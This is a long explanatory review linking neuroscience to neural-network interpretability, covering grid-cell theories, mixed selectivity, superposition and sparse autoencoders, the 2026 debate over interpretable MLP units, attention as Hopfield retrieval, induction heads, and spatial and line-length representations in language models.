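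Another approach requires distances between activation patterns to match physical distances, at least for nearby places. Markus Pettersen and colleagues used it to obtain hexagonal grids without place-cell targets or path integration, by also requiring non-negative activations and limiting their total. The designers still have to choose what counts as "nearby", and this distance sets the spacing of the grid. Dorrell and Whittington show that the requirement favours an intermediate frequency, much as a difference of Gaussians does. The resulting lattices fall into two orientations about 30° apart, unlike those in real modules. Adding path integration aligns them.

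So path integration does seem to explain something, although not the hexagons. William Dorrell, James Whittington and colleagues expressed its contribution in 2023 as a condition on the code:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

Here g(x) is the list of activations at position x, and W(Δx) is a table of weights that depends on the movement Δx but not on the starting point. The same step must update the code correctly from anywhere, as in the corridor. A wave satisfies this condition. Suppose two units store a position as cos(kx) and sin(kx). A step of length d then gives

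cos(k(x + d)) = cos(kd) cos(kx) − sin(kd) sin(kx)

and a similar equation holds for the sine. The weights cos(kd) and sin(kd) depend only on the length of the step. An arbitrary collection of bumps has no such rule, so the condition forces a code with limited resources to use a small number of waves. This explains why cells in a module share a lattice and differ only by a shift, without anybody specifying the shape of a place cell.

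To get several modules, the theory also needs a suitable measure of how well the code separates positions. Many earlier models used a measure that keeps rewarding a network for pushing two codes further apart when they are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and colleagues used one that stops doing so:

confusion = e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between the codes for two positions and σ sets how much separation is enough. Increasing d from 0.5σ to σ lowers the confusion by 0.28, but increasing it from 3σ to 3.5σ lowers it by less than 0.01. The network therefore gains most by working on positions that it still mixes up, and combining modules with different spacings is a good way to do this.

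Dorrell and Whittington compared the best codes under each combination of conditions, always with few neurons and non-negative activations:

| Measure of separation | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding extra distance | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Stops rewarding extra distance | Cells with several irregular fields | Several modules of grid cells |

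In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and colleagues, who had criticized the early models, reached a similar result by training recurrent networks without place-cell targets. The loss instead rewarded codes that kept different positions apart, preserved distances between nearby positions and used little activity, and the design made the networks update their codes from their movements. The networks developed several modules of grid cells. Trained networks can therefore form grids without special targets, and it would be wrong to summarize the controversy as showing otherwise.

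These newer conditions are easier to justify than a difference of softmaxes, since almost any useful code for position should distinguish between places and be efficient. But the researchers still knew which pattern they wanted and chose the terms of the loss accordingly. New predictions are a better test. The theory of Dorrell and colleagues predicted that neighbouring modules should be tilted at small angles to each other, which agrees with measurements. Theories of this kind also tend to predict regular lattices in three dimensions, but recordings from animals moving in three dimensions have found irregularly scattered fields. That could mean the brain's grid system is specialised for flat surfaces, or that the theories are missing something.

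### The missing mechanism

Dorrell and Whittington's January 2026 review is the most optimistic recent assessment. They believe the field largely agrees that grid cells are an accurate code for position that supports path integration under biological limits, such as low and non-negative firing rates. One of the successful theories is their own, so they are not neutral, but Sorscher, Schaeffer and Khona all read earlier drafts. They acknowledge that nobody has established exactly which constraints are necessary, especially in standard recurrent networks.

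The largest gap concerns the conjunctive cells. In the leading model of the biological circuit, a pure grid cell excites conjunctive cells that share its lattice but each prefer a different direction of movement. Each conjunctive cell sends its signal back to a grid cell whose lattice is shifted slightly in the direction the conjunctive cell prefers. When the animal moves east, the conjunctive cells that prefer east are most active, and they push activity towards the grid cells for positions further east. Estimates of the connections between these cells in real brains match this shift.

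People designed that model by hand. Dorrell and Whittington write that no one has reported a trained model that path-integrates by this mechanism. In the networks that have produced several modules without place-cell targets, movement changes the weights directly, so no units combine a lattice with a direction. Standard recurrent networks, which receive velocity as an ordinary input, could develop such units, but the ones researchers have examined rely on bands instead. So even trained networks with hexagonal grids like a rat's appear to update their position in a different way.

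## From single units to population codes, 2013 to 2026

The torus in the navigation networks was visible only in the joint activity of hundreds of units. Neuroscientists had also found single neurons hard to interpret. Outside the sensory areas, many neurons respond to odd combinations of things, and their tuning curves don't suggest any particular job. During the 2010s, a growing number of researchers studied whole populations of neurons instead of single ones.

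### Mixed selectivity

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues argued that these odd neurons are useful because they respond to combinations. The team reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had seen two objects in turn and then had to either recognise or reproduce the sequence. There were 24 conditions, from 12 sequences and two tasks. Many neurons showed mixed selectivity, for example by responding to an object only when it came first and only in one of the tasks.

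The researchers added noise to the data until no single neuron's average activity differed between the two tasks. A linear readout, which compares a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity with a threshold, could still tell the tasks apart.

"Exclusive or" shows what a readout gains from mixtures. Let a be 1 if the task is to reproduce the sequence, and b be 1 if the first object was a flower. The readout should respond when exactly one of these is true. If one neuron carries a and another carries b, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a positive threshold t, both w₁ and w₂ must exceed t. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the readout wrongly responds when both are true. A neuron that carries the sum a + b doesn't help, because the readout could have added them itself. A neuron that responds only to the combination does:

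| a | b | Mixed neuron: max(0, a + b − 1) | Readout: a + b − 2 × mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

There are 16 ways to sort these four conditions into two groups. A linear readout can produce 14 of them from the two specialised neurons, and all 16 if the mixed neuron is added. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many such sortings the monkeys' neurons allowed and found that it was close to the maximum. The number dropped sharply on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, even though the neurons still encoded the objects' identities. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the monkeys needed the mixed responses as well as the information about each object.

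Mixtures can make a readout generalise less well. A readout that learned to detect *a* from a neuron specialised for it will work whatever *b* is, but one that relied on neurons tuned to particular combinations may fail on a combination that was not in its training data.

### The Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views

David Barack and John Krakauer named the two ways of thinking in 2021. The "Sherringtonian" view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition through specific neurons and the connections between them, as one would explain a reflex. The "Hopfieldian" view, after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it through a space of activity patterns and how a population's state moves through that space, and treats the details of which cell connects to which as secondary. Barack and Krakauer argued that only the Hopfieldian view can explain cognition.

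Two years later Andy Zou and colleagues adopted this view by name for language models, in a programme they called representation engineering. They classed the study of units and circuits as Sherringtonian and focused their own work on patterns across whole layers. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they ran a model on pairs of prompts, one asking for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one, and extracted the main direction in which the paired activations differed. They then checked whether adding this direction to the activations or subtracting it made the model's answers more or less honest.

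Neuroscience gave Zou and colleagues a justification for working this way, but their method doesn't depend on it. An experiment that changes a model's honesty by adding a direction to its activations would be just as informative if each neuron in the brain represented a single concept. Engineers had been doing arithmetic with word vectors since 2013, and the residual stream has no natural units to study.

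### Superposition

A more pressing problem for researchers on the Sherringtonian side was that many units seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one unit in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The best-known example is a unit in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

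Superposition became the leading explanation for these polysemantic units. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in networks small enough to draw. A list of features x, such as "there is a cat" and "there is a car", has to pass through a hidden layer h with fewer numbers than there are features:

h = Wx

x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

loss = average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, and the model uses the transpose of W to recover the features. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each feature is usually zero, and sparsity is the fraction of the time that it is zero.

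The trained network's solution for five features and two hidden numbers depended on how sparse the features were. When all the features were always active, the network gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

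The pentagon works because of the non-linear step. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and cos 72° is about 0.31, so turning on one feature also adds 0.31 to the reading for each of its neighbours. A negative bias removes this interference. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and the bias b is −0.447, turning on feature 1 gives a reading of exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the others.

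Two active features cause trouble. If features 1 and 3 are both on, their readings fall below zero and disappear, while feature 2, which lies between them, comes out at 0.45. This is the same ambiguity that led Jeffrey Bowers to expect dedicated units in short-term memory. How much it matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose all five are equally important and each is either off or fully on. The table compares this pentagon with a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average value for the other three:

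| How often each feature is on | Average loss, two features stored | Average loss, pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.51 |

So a network gains from overlapping directions only when its features are rare. Features are plausibly rare in language, since any one sentence contains very few of the things a model can recognise. Superposition would also explain why units look confusing. In the pentagon, each of the two hidden numbers changes with most or all of the five features, even though the features are unrelated.

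The toy model shows that superposition can happen, but not that superposition explains any unit in a real network. Its hidden layer has no non-linear step, so it is closer to the residual stream than to MLP units. Elhage and colleagues also studied hidden layers with a non-linear step and found polysemantic units in some of them.

### What sparse autoencoders found

If a layer stores rare features along overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions from the activations. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding had solved the same kind of problem for photographs in 1996. A sparse autoencoder applies the idea to a list of activations a:

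f = max(0, Ea + c)

â = Df + d

loss = |a − â|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The columns of D are the learned dictionary, f gives the amount of each direction present, and the last term penalises using many directions at once. A sparse autoencoder computes f in one step with the weights E instead of searching for the best values for each activation, which makes it practical for billions of activations.

In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP units. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* reports that the autoencoders had from about 2,000 to about 100,000 features each. A rater who didn't know which were units and which were features scored them out of 14 for how clear and consistent their meaning was. The median feature scored 12, and the median unit scored 0 because the rater couldn't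 form any hypothesis about it.

In May 2024 the company applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

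These were striking results, but the autoencoders also lost a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing a single layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought this was probably true but found the conversion to computing power hard to do accurately. He still expected the method to be useful.

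Tests of sparse autoencoders in 2025 were discouraging. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the autoencoders with simple probes, which are linear classifiers trained directly on activations, on 113 labelled text datasets. They included conditions where autoencoders might help, such as few examples, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. Autoencoder features did better on some datasets, but adding them to the available methods gave no consistent improvement. In March 2025 Nanda's team at DeepMind reported that simple probes were also better at detecting harmful requests, and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

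A probe needs labelled examples of something people already know to look for. Autoencoders might still find concepts nobody had thought of, but these comparisons didn't test that. A second reason for caution recalls the dead salmon. Autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can get aggregate scores similar to those for trained models, so a good score doesn't show that the features come from anything the model learned.

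### Did superposition come from neuroscience?

The superposition hypothesis mostly did not come from neuroscience. Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata arrived at it in 2019 by following the weights of InceptionV1, where a car detector seemed to spread into a set of units for dogs. The mathematics of recovering many rare signals from a few measurements comes from signal processing, and psychologists had written about distributed representations long before. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky with pointing out in 1986 that a network's concepts need not line up with its units. The field's tool, the sparse autoencoder, does have a precursor in visual neuroscience.

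Mixed selectivity and superposition both predict units that respond to several things, but they solve opposite problems. In Rigotti's monkeys, neurons with mixed selectivity spread combinations of a few task variables over more dimensions, so that a readout could separate them. Superposition packs many variables into a smaller number of dimensions, which makes them harder to separate. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, and a unit that responds to two things could be an example of either or neither.

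### The return to single units in 2026

Researchers never stopped working on MLP units, and by 2026 some of the results were encouraging. Arora and colleagues reported in January 2026 that MLP units were as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features. About 100 units were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. But most researchers still regarded units as a poor place to look. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, described polysemantic units as widespread and a fundamental obstacle.

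In October Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the explanation he and Olah had proposed. His informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents its claims as a working hypothesis. It begins with InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable units. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the units in that layer easy to interpret.

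Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of units causes superposition, units in the smallest networks should combine unrelated things the most. Instead, the smallest networks had broader units, such as one for many kinds of car, where larger networks had separate units for particular kinds. This is the most direct evidence in the essay against superposition in the units of image networks. It doesn't show how the original InceptionV1 stored things, though, because a different architecture may store them differently.

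Cammarata re-examined the two famous examples from the original network. No later unit appears to use the car information that had seemed hidden among the dog units, so there is no reason to think the network was storing it there. The unit for cats and cars responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

### What "90% have one main job" means

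The claim about language models concerns Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Its MLP units differ from the three-pixel unit. Each computes two weighted sums of its inputs, u and g, and multiplies them after passing g through a smooth gate:

activation = u × g/(1 + e^(−g))

If g is 3, the gated value is about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u is 2 and −5.7 when u is −2. A unit can therefore be strongly active in either direction, and Cammarata treats each sign, or "pole", separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

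Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure. Much of the difference may come from better tools, which can reveal patterns that earlier ones missed. Cammarata's team first thought that a unit for the *Titanic* responded to unrelated things, because their tool examined only the preceding text. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the unit was responding to signs that the word "boat" was about to appear.

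The standard is also easier to meet than "one unit, one thing". A unit with one clear function at each pole counts as two successes, even if the functions are unrelated. The figure also depends on how far down the range of activations one looks, as Cammarata acknowledges. For example, a Donald Trump unit responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Gale and colleagues had raised the same issue about units in AlexNet.

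A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a unit grows new responses out of old ones. One unit began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit would probably call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The unit's development is good evidence that they are connected in this case. But an inventive observer can find a link between almost any two things, so the general claim needs a control, such as asking judges who don't know the hypothesis to rate how related the responses are in both real and randomly matched pairs.

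In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the idea more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each unit, they traced which earlier units drove it and which later units used its output, rather than judging whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most units had only one mode, or one that was far more important than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

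They also had AI agents write a description of each unit and tested what the description could predict. Given only the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. That is an easy test, because even a vague description such as "medical text" would rule out most random passages. In a harder simulation test, the researchers ablated a unit and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results show much more than that a unit's top examples look alike.

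### What a unit writes

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a unit adds to the residual stream when it fires. *Toy Models* and most later work had examined what makes a unit fire. An MLP unit always adds its activation multiplied by the same vector w, so it can move the stream only in the direction of w or, when its activation is negative, −w.

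To read these vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a 2026 method for finding which words an activation disposes a language model to say. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases the unit makes the model more disposed to say "John", although it is plainly polysemantic when judged by its inputs. An automated description of what activates the unit didn't mention the name.

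In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved units' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers a second objection to studying units, that each layer might use its own code.

The 1% measures something different from the older reports of polysemantic units, so it doesn't contradict them. The John unit still has at least two unrelated triggers, united by a word rather than a person. The 1% also doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, which counts a unit's jobs, including what activates it. The J-lens may also be biased toward tidy answers, since it translates every vector into words and could miss content that no single word expresses.

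Facts turned out to be spread over many units. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many units before a model got a fact wrong, although those units generally represented related concepts. A group of units, each with a readable meaning, therefore seems to produce the fact. This is closer to Barlow's small groups of informative cells than to a grandmother cell, and it fits the Hopfieldian idea that the population carries the content.

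Units that people can interpret might be useful even if the theory behind them is incomplete. Shone and Dunlap report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that single units detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single units worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour.

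### The replies

Some researchers objected that Cammarata had claimed too much. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Nanda thought the essay stretched the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's numbers, because someone could know what each part of a network represents without understanding how the parts work together.

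The most detailed reply tests how many units a model needs at once. Tigges and colleagues had found that their model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 7.8% of expert activations for each token and set the rest to zero. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many units 23 open models had to keep. The share fell as models grew, but the number rose:

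| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Units needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

inneratom-ai also counted an expert that is always active, which the original test had left alone. This put the share kept under Tigges and colleagues' rule at about 18% in the model they had used. A 2.9% rise in loss may not be negligible either. Bushnaq warned in 2024 that a small rise can mean a large fall in ability, particularly when the loss is already low.

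This shows that explaining one token in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of units, even if every unit had a perfect label. It is not evidence that individual units are hard to understand. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the 90% estimate itself, but planned a labelling study to do so.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where dimensions are scarce and compression is more necessary, but not in the MLP units, because overlapping features in both places would create too much interference. If this is correct, researchers who study the units and researchers who look for directions in the stream are both using suitable methods.

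The single-unit view has therefore come back in a weaker form than the one Lettvin joked about. There is now good evidence that people can describe the outputs and strong activations of many MLP units in language models. There is much less evidence that each unit stands for one thing, or that one unit is enough for any concept. The 90% figure remains one team's preliminary estimate. The interpretability team at Anthropic, where much of the work on superposition began, has moved away from trying to decompose whole models into parts of any kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now focuses more on immediate safety problems and on describing what models are thinking at other levels of abstraction.

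## Hippocampal analogies for transformers, 2020 to 2026

Engineers designed the transformer to translate text and did not model it on the brain. Any resemblance to a brain area is therefore less likely to be built in than the one between convolutional networks and the visual cortex. Since 2020 several groups have compared transformers with the hippocampus, which helps animals remember events and keep track of where they are.

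### Attention as associative memory

In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. It changes its activations step by step until they settle, usually on the stored pattern most similar to the damaged copy. Neuroscientists have used such networks to model how the hippocampus completes a memory from a fragment. The original design stores only about 14 patterns per 100 units, even if small errors are acceptable.

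Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version with a far greater capacity. If the stored patterns are x₁, x₂ and so on, and ξ is the network's current state, the network minimises this energy, apart from constants:

E = ½ ξ·ξ − (1/β) log Σᵢ e^(β xᵢ·ξ)

The second term lowers the energy when the state is similar to a stored pattern, and the first keeps the state from growing without limit. Each step replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

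new ξ = Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ, where pᵢ = e^(β xᵢ·ξ) / Σⱼ e^(β xⱼ·ξ)

The larger the constant β, the more weight the best match gets. Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the damaged copy is (1, 0.2). Its similarities to the two patterns are 1.2 and 0.8. If β is 10, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and a single step gives (1, 0.96), which is almost the first pattern. If β is 1, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, and further steps bring the state closer to (1, 0), the average of the two patterns.

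An attention head in a transformer does nearly the same thing. It computes three vectors from the residual stream at each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the available tokens and turns the similarities into weights with the formula above, where β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key. It then adds up the values using those weights. The query corresponds to the damaged copy and the keys to the stored patterns.

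An attention head searches the keys and returns the values, whereas a Hopfield network returns the patterns it searched. Ramsauer and colleagues get the standard attention formula by multiplying the retrieved pattern by another matrix, then applying that matrix to the original token vectors instead of the keys. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) states an exact match only for a single head that uses the token vectors unchanged as queries, keys and values. A head also takes only one retrieval step, though Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one step is enough when the stored patterns are well separated.

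The equivalence follows from the formula, so it also holds for a transformer with random weights and doesn't show whether training has taught a head to retrieve anything. To find out, Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many tokens accounted for 90% of each head's attention in BERT, a language model from Google. In the lower layers, many heads spread that 90% over more than half of the tokens, so they were averaging over the text rather than retrieving a particular item. Some heads in the middle layers concentrated it on at most one token in 32. "Memory retrieval" is a reasonable description of those heads, but not of attention in general.

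### Induction heads and the recall of word lists

The best-understood retrieval mechanism in language models is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "cat" again, an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "table", the word that followed the first "cat", and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Two heads can implement this. The first copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next token, so the stream at "table" also records that the previous token was "cat". The induction head then uses this information to attend to "table" and copy it.

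Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compared these heads with a model of how people recall lists. In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then repeat them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to continue with one of its neighbours on the list, more often a later word than an earlier one. The context maintenance and retrieval model, or CMR, explains this with a mental context that changes gradually:

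new context = ρ × old context + β × current word, where ρ = √(1 − β²)

If β is 0.7, the latest word has a weight of 0.7 in the context, the word before it 0.5 and the one before that 0.36. CMR links each word to the context it appeared in. Neighbouring words have similar contexts, so recalling one makes the others easier to recall. If β is 1, the context contains only the latest word, and the model recalls the list in order.

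Li and colleagues showed that the equations of the context maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model have the form of a two-layer transformer with simplified attention. The first layer finds the context in which the current word appeared before, and the second finds the word that followed. The main difference is that CMR updates its context one word at a time, while a transformer has all its token positions available at once.

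They then tested real models on a sequence of 100 common words, repeated once. For each head, they measured the average attention score from a repeated word to positions up to five places before or after its first occurrence, and fitted CMR to these scores. Across 12 models, CMR's average error was 0.11 for the 20 heads that behaved most like induction heads, compared with 1.0 for a bell curve with the same number of adjustable constants.

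The bell curve is a weak baseline because it has to be symmetrical around its peak, and human recall is not. CMR also fitted some heads that attend to the earlier copy of the same word instead of the word after it, so a good fit doesn't show that a head is an induction head.

In an ablation test on ordinary web text, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best. This usually reduced a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text more than removing the same number of heads at random did. But they acknowledge that these heads may matter for reasons unrelated to their resemblance to human memory. Many are induction heads, which would be useful even without a human-like preference for neighbouring words.

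In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and measured what the models predicted next. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffles. Most of the models gave a sharply higher probability only to the word that had immediately followed the repeated word in the list, whereas a person recalling the list would favour several words near the repeated one. Llama showed almost no preference, and one version of Mistral favoured repeating the same word.

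Ablating induction heads weakened the preference for the next word. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, ablating the 100 strongest induction heads lowered the probability of that word from about 0.04 to 0.014, while ablating 100 other heads raised it to 0.069. In a separate test, a version of Llama had to copy lists of 14 letters. It produced the correct next letter 98% of the time with all its heads intact, 28% without 50 induction heads, and 90% without 50 other heads.

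Induction heads retrieve items from earlier text, but the models mostly recite them in order, whereas people jump around among neighbouring items. Li and colleagues may have found a more human-like spread partly because they fitted the raw attention scores. The softmax step turns a difference of 4 between two scores into a 55-fold difference in attention, so a spread that looks human in the scores may barely affect the output. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the models' sharper pattern is probably specific to transformers and not a reproduction of human memory.

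### A hippocampal model rewritten as a transformer

Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so engineers give transformers a position encoding, a set of numbers that identifies each token's place in the sequence. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) connected these encodings with grid cells and place cells.

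The starting point was the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that Whittington and others published in 2020. It moves through a simulated space and predicts what it will find next. For example, it might start at a cat, go north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should predict the cat, although it has never taken that step before. To get this right in new surroundings, it has to learn that these four moves bring it back to where it started.

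One part of the model updates a position code g by path integration, and another part stores each position together with the observation x made there. Whittington and colleagues simplified retrieval to a single step without a non-linear function. Apart from constants, it becomes

retrieved observation = Σ (current g · past g) × past x

summed over everything the model has visited. This is attention without the softmax, with positions as queries and keys and observations as values. After the four moves, the current g matches the first one, so the model retrieves the cat.

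The researchers then turned the model into a working transformer, which required some changes to the standard design. Queries and keys had to be identical and depend only on position, and values had to depend only on observations. The model could attend only to past moments, as most language models already do. The biggest change was replacing fixed position encodings with recurrent ones, so that each action multiplied the current encoding by a learned table of weights specific to that action. With these changes, some of the encodings developed maps resembling those of grid cells, and others resembled those of band cells, which respond in parallel stripes.

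That last change builds path integration into the network. It is nearly the same condition that Dorrell and colleagues later used to derive grids, so the result supports their explanation of grid cells more than it shows how ordinary transformers work. The network also has "memory neurons" that each respond in one place, like place cells. Each compares the current position with one stored position, so we would expect it to respond most strongly near that position.

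Whittington and colleagues write that the relationship rests on the mathematics linking transformers to models of the hippocampus, not on cells that look similar in both. They also point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language well, which makes the hippocampus an unlikely counterpart to a language model.

### Maps of the world in language models

Researchers soon looked for spatial codes in ordinary language models too. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. A linear probe trained on some of the places could predict the latitude and longitude of the rest. For the largest model, it explained 91% of the variation worldwide but only 36% for places within New York City. Similar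 probes recovered the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe can find a map that the model never uses. The map may even come from the probe's training rather than from the model. If the model stores only which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's coordinates during training and use them to locate the place. To test this, the researchers left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe still did far better than chance on those countries, but it tended to get their positions relative to other countries right and their absolute positions wrong. The researchers called this weak evidence that the model itself contains a map.

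They also found single units that tracked location or date. Changing one "time" unit altered the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book. This shows that the unit affects the output, but it is not evidence about the map. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on spatial representations in two smaller language models and changed the models' next-word predictions and performance on a geographical task.

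The map may instead come from simple statistics of which words occur together. Older programs that give each word one fixed vector can also recover the rough positions of cities. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses such vectors as a control for published findings and notes that Gurnee and Tegmark didn't run this control on their data.

Place cells track an animal's own location, which is different from knowing where Paris is. Gurnee and Tegmark mentioned place and grid cells only in closing, as a possible inspiration for later work. Language models also represent the layout of objects described in a text. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), pushing the activations along a spatial direction changed a model's answers about which object was above another. But *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that these representations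 faded quickly and differed from task to task, whereas the brain uses the same map for many tasks.

### How a language model measures a line of text

Researchers found a closer match to place cells in how language models predict line breaks. Much of the models' training text has lines of fixed width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the line width, and the length of the next word. None of these is in the input, which consists only of tokens.

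Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a limited line length. In one of their examples, the limit is 50 characters. The last line has 42 so far, and the next word would be "aluminum", followed by a full stop. With the space before it, that takes ten characters, but only eight remain, so the model starts a new line.

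Gurnee and colleagues used a method related to sparse autoencoders to break a transformer's activations into directions. Ten of these directions responded to the number of characters since the last line break, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They compared these directions to place cells in an animal running along a track, because each responds over one stretch and the stretches overlap. The directions' ranges also get wider as the count goes up, much as brains represent larger numbers less precisely.

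The ten directions are samples from one continuous code. When the researchers averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of its variance. This code resembles the continuous code for angle in InceptionV1's curve detectors.

Several attention heads in the first layer build the count by estimating how many tokens have passed since the last line break, multiplying by a typical token length of about four characters, and correcting for tokens that are longer or shorter. Each head alone produces an almost straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. Heads in the next layer sharpen the estimate. The model represents the width of earlier lines as a second curve, at the tokens that end those lines.

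A two-dimensional version shows why curves are useful. Suppose the model stores a count of i characters as a point on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a line width of k as a point at 2k degrees. An attention head can rotate the first code by 10 degrees before comparing the two. The similarity is then

cos(2k − 2i − 10)

The head attends most strongly to the earlier line break when k − i is 5, meaning five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the model stored each number as a length along a straight line, the comparison would multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing, with no peak to mark the edge of the text.

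The peak in this example is too broad to be very useful, because the similarity is still 0.91 with 17 characters left. The model's actual representation curves through more dimensions, which makes nearby counts easier to tell apart. The model also uses several of these "boundary heads", each with a different offset. One head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the summed outputs of three heads distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues compare the resulting features to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a certain distance from a wall.

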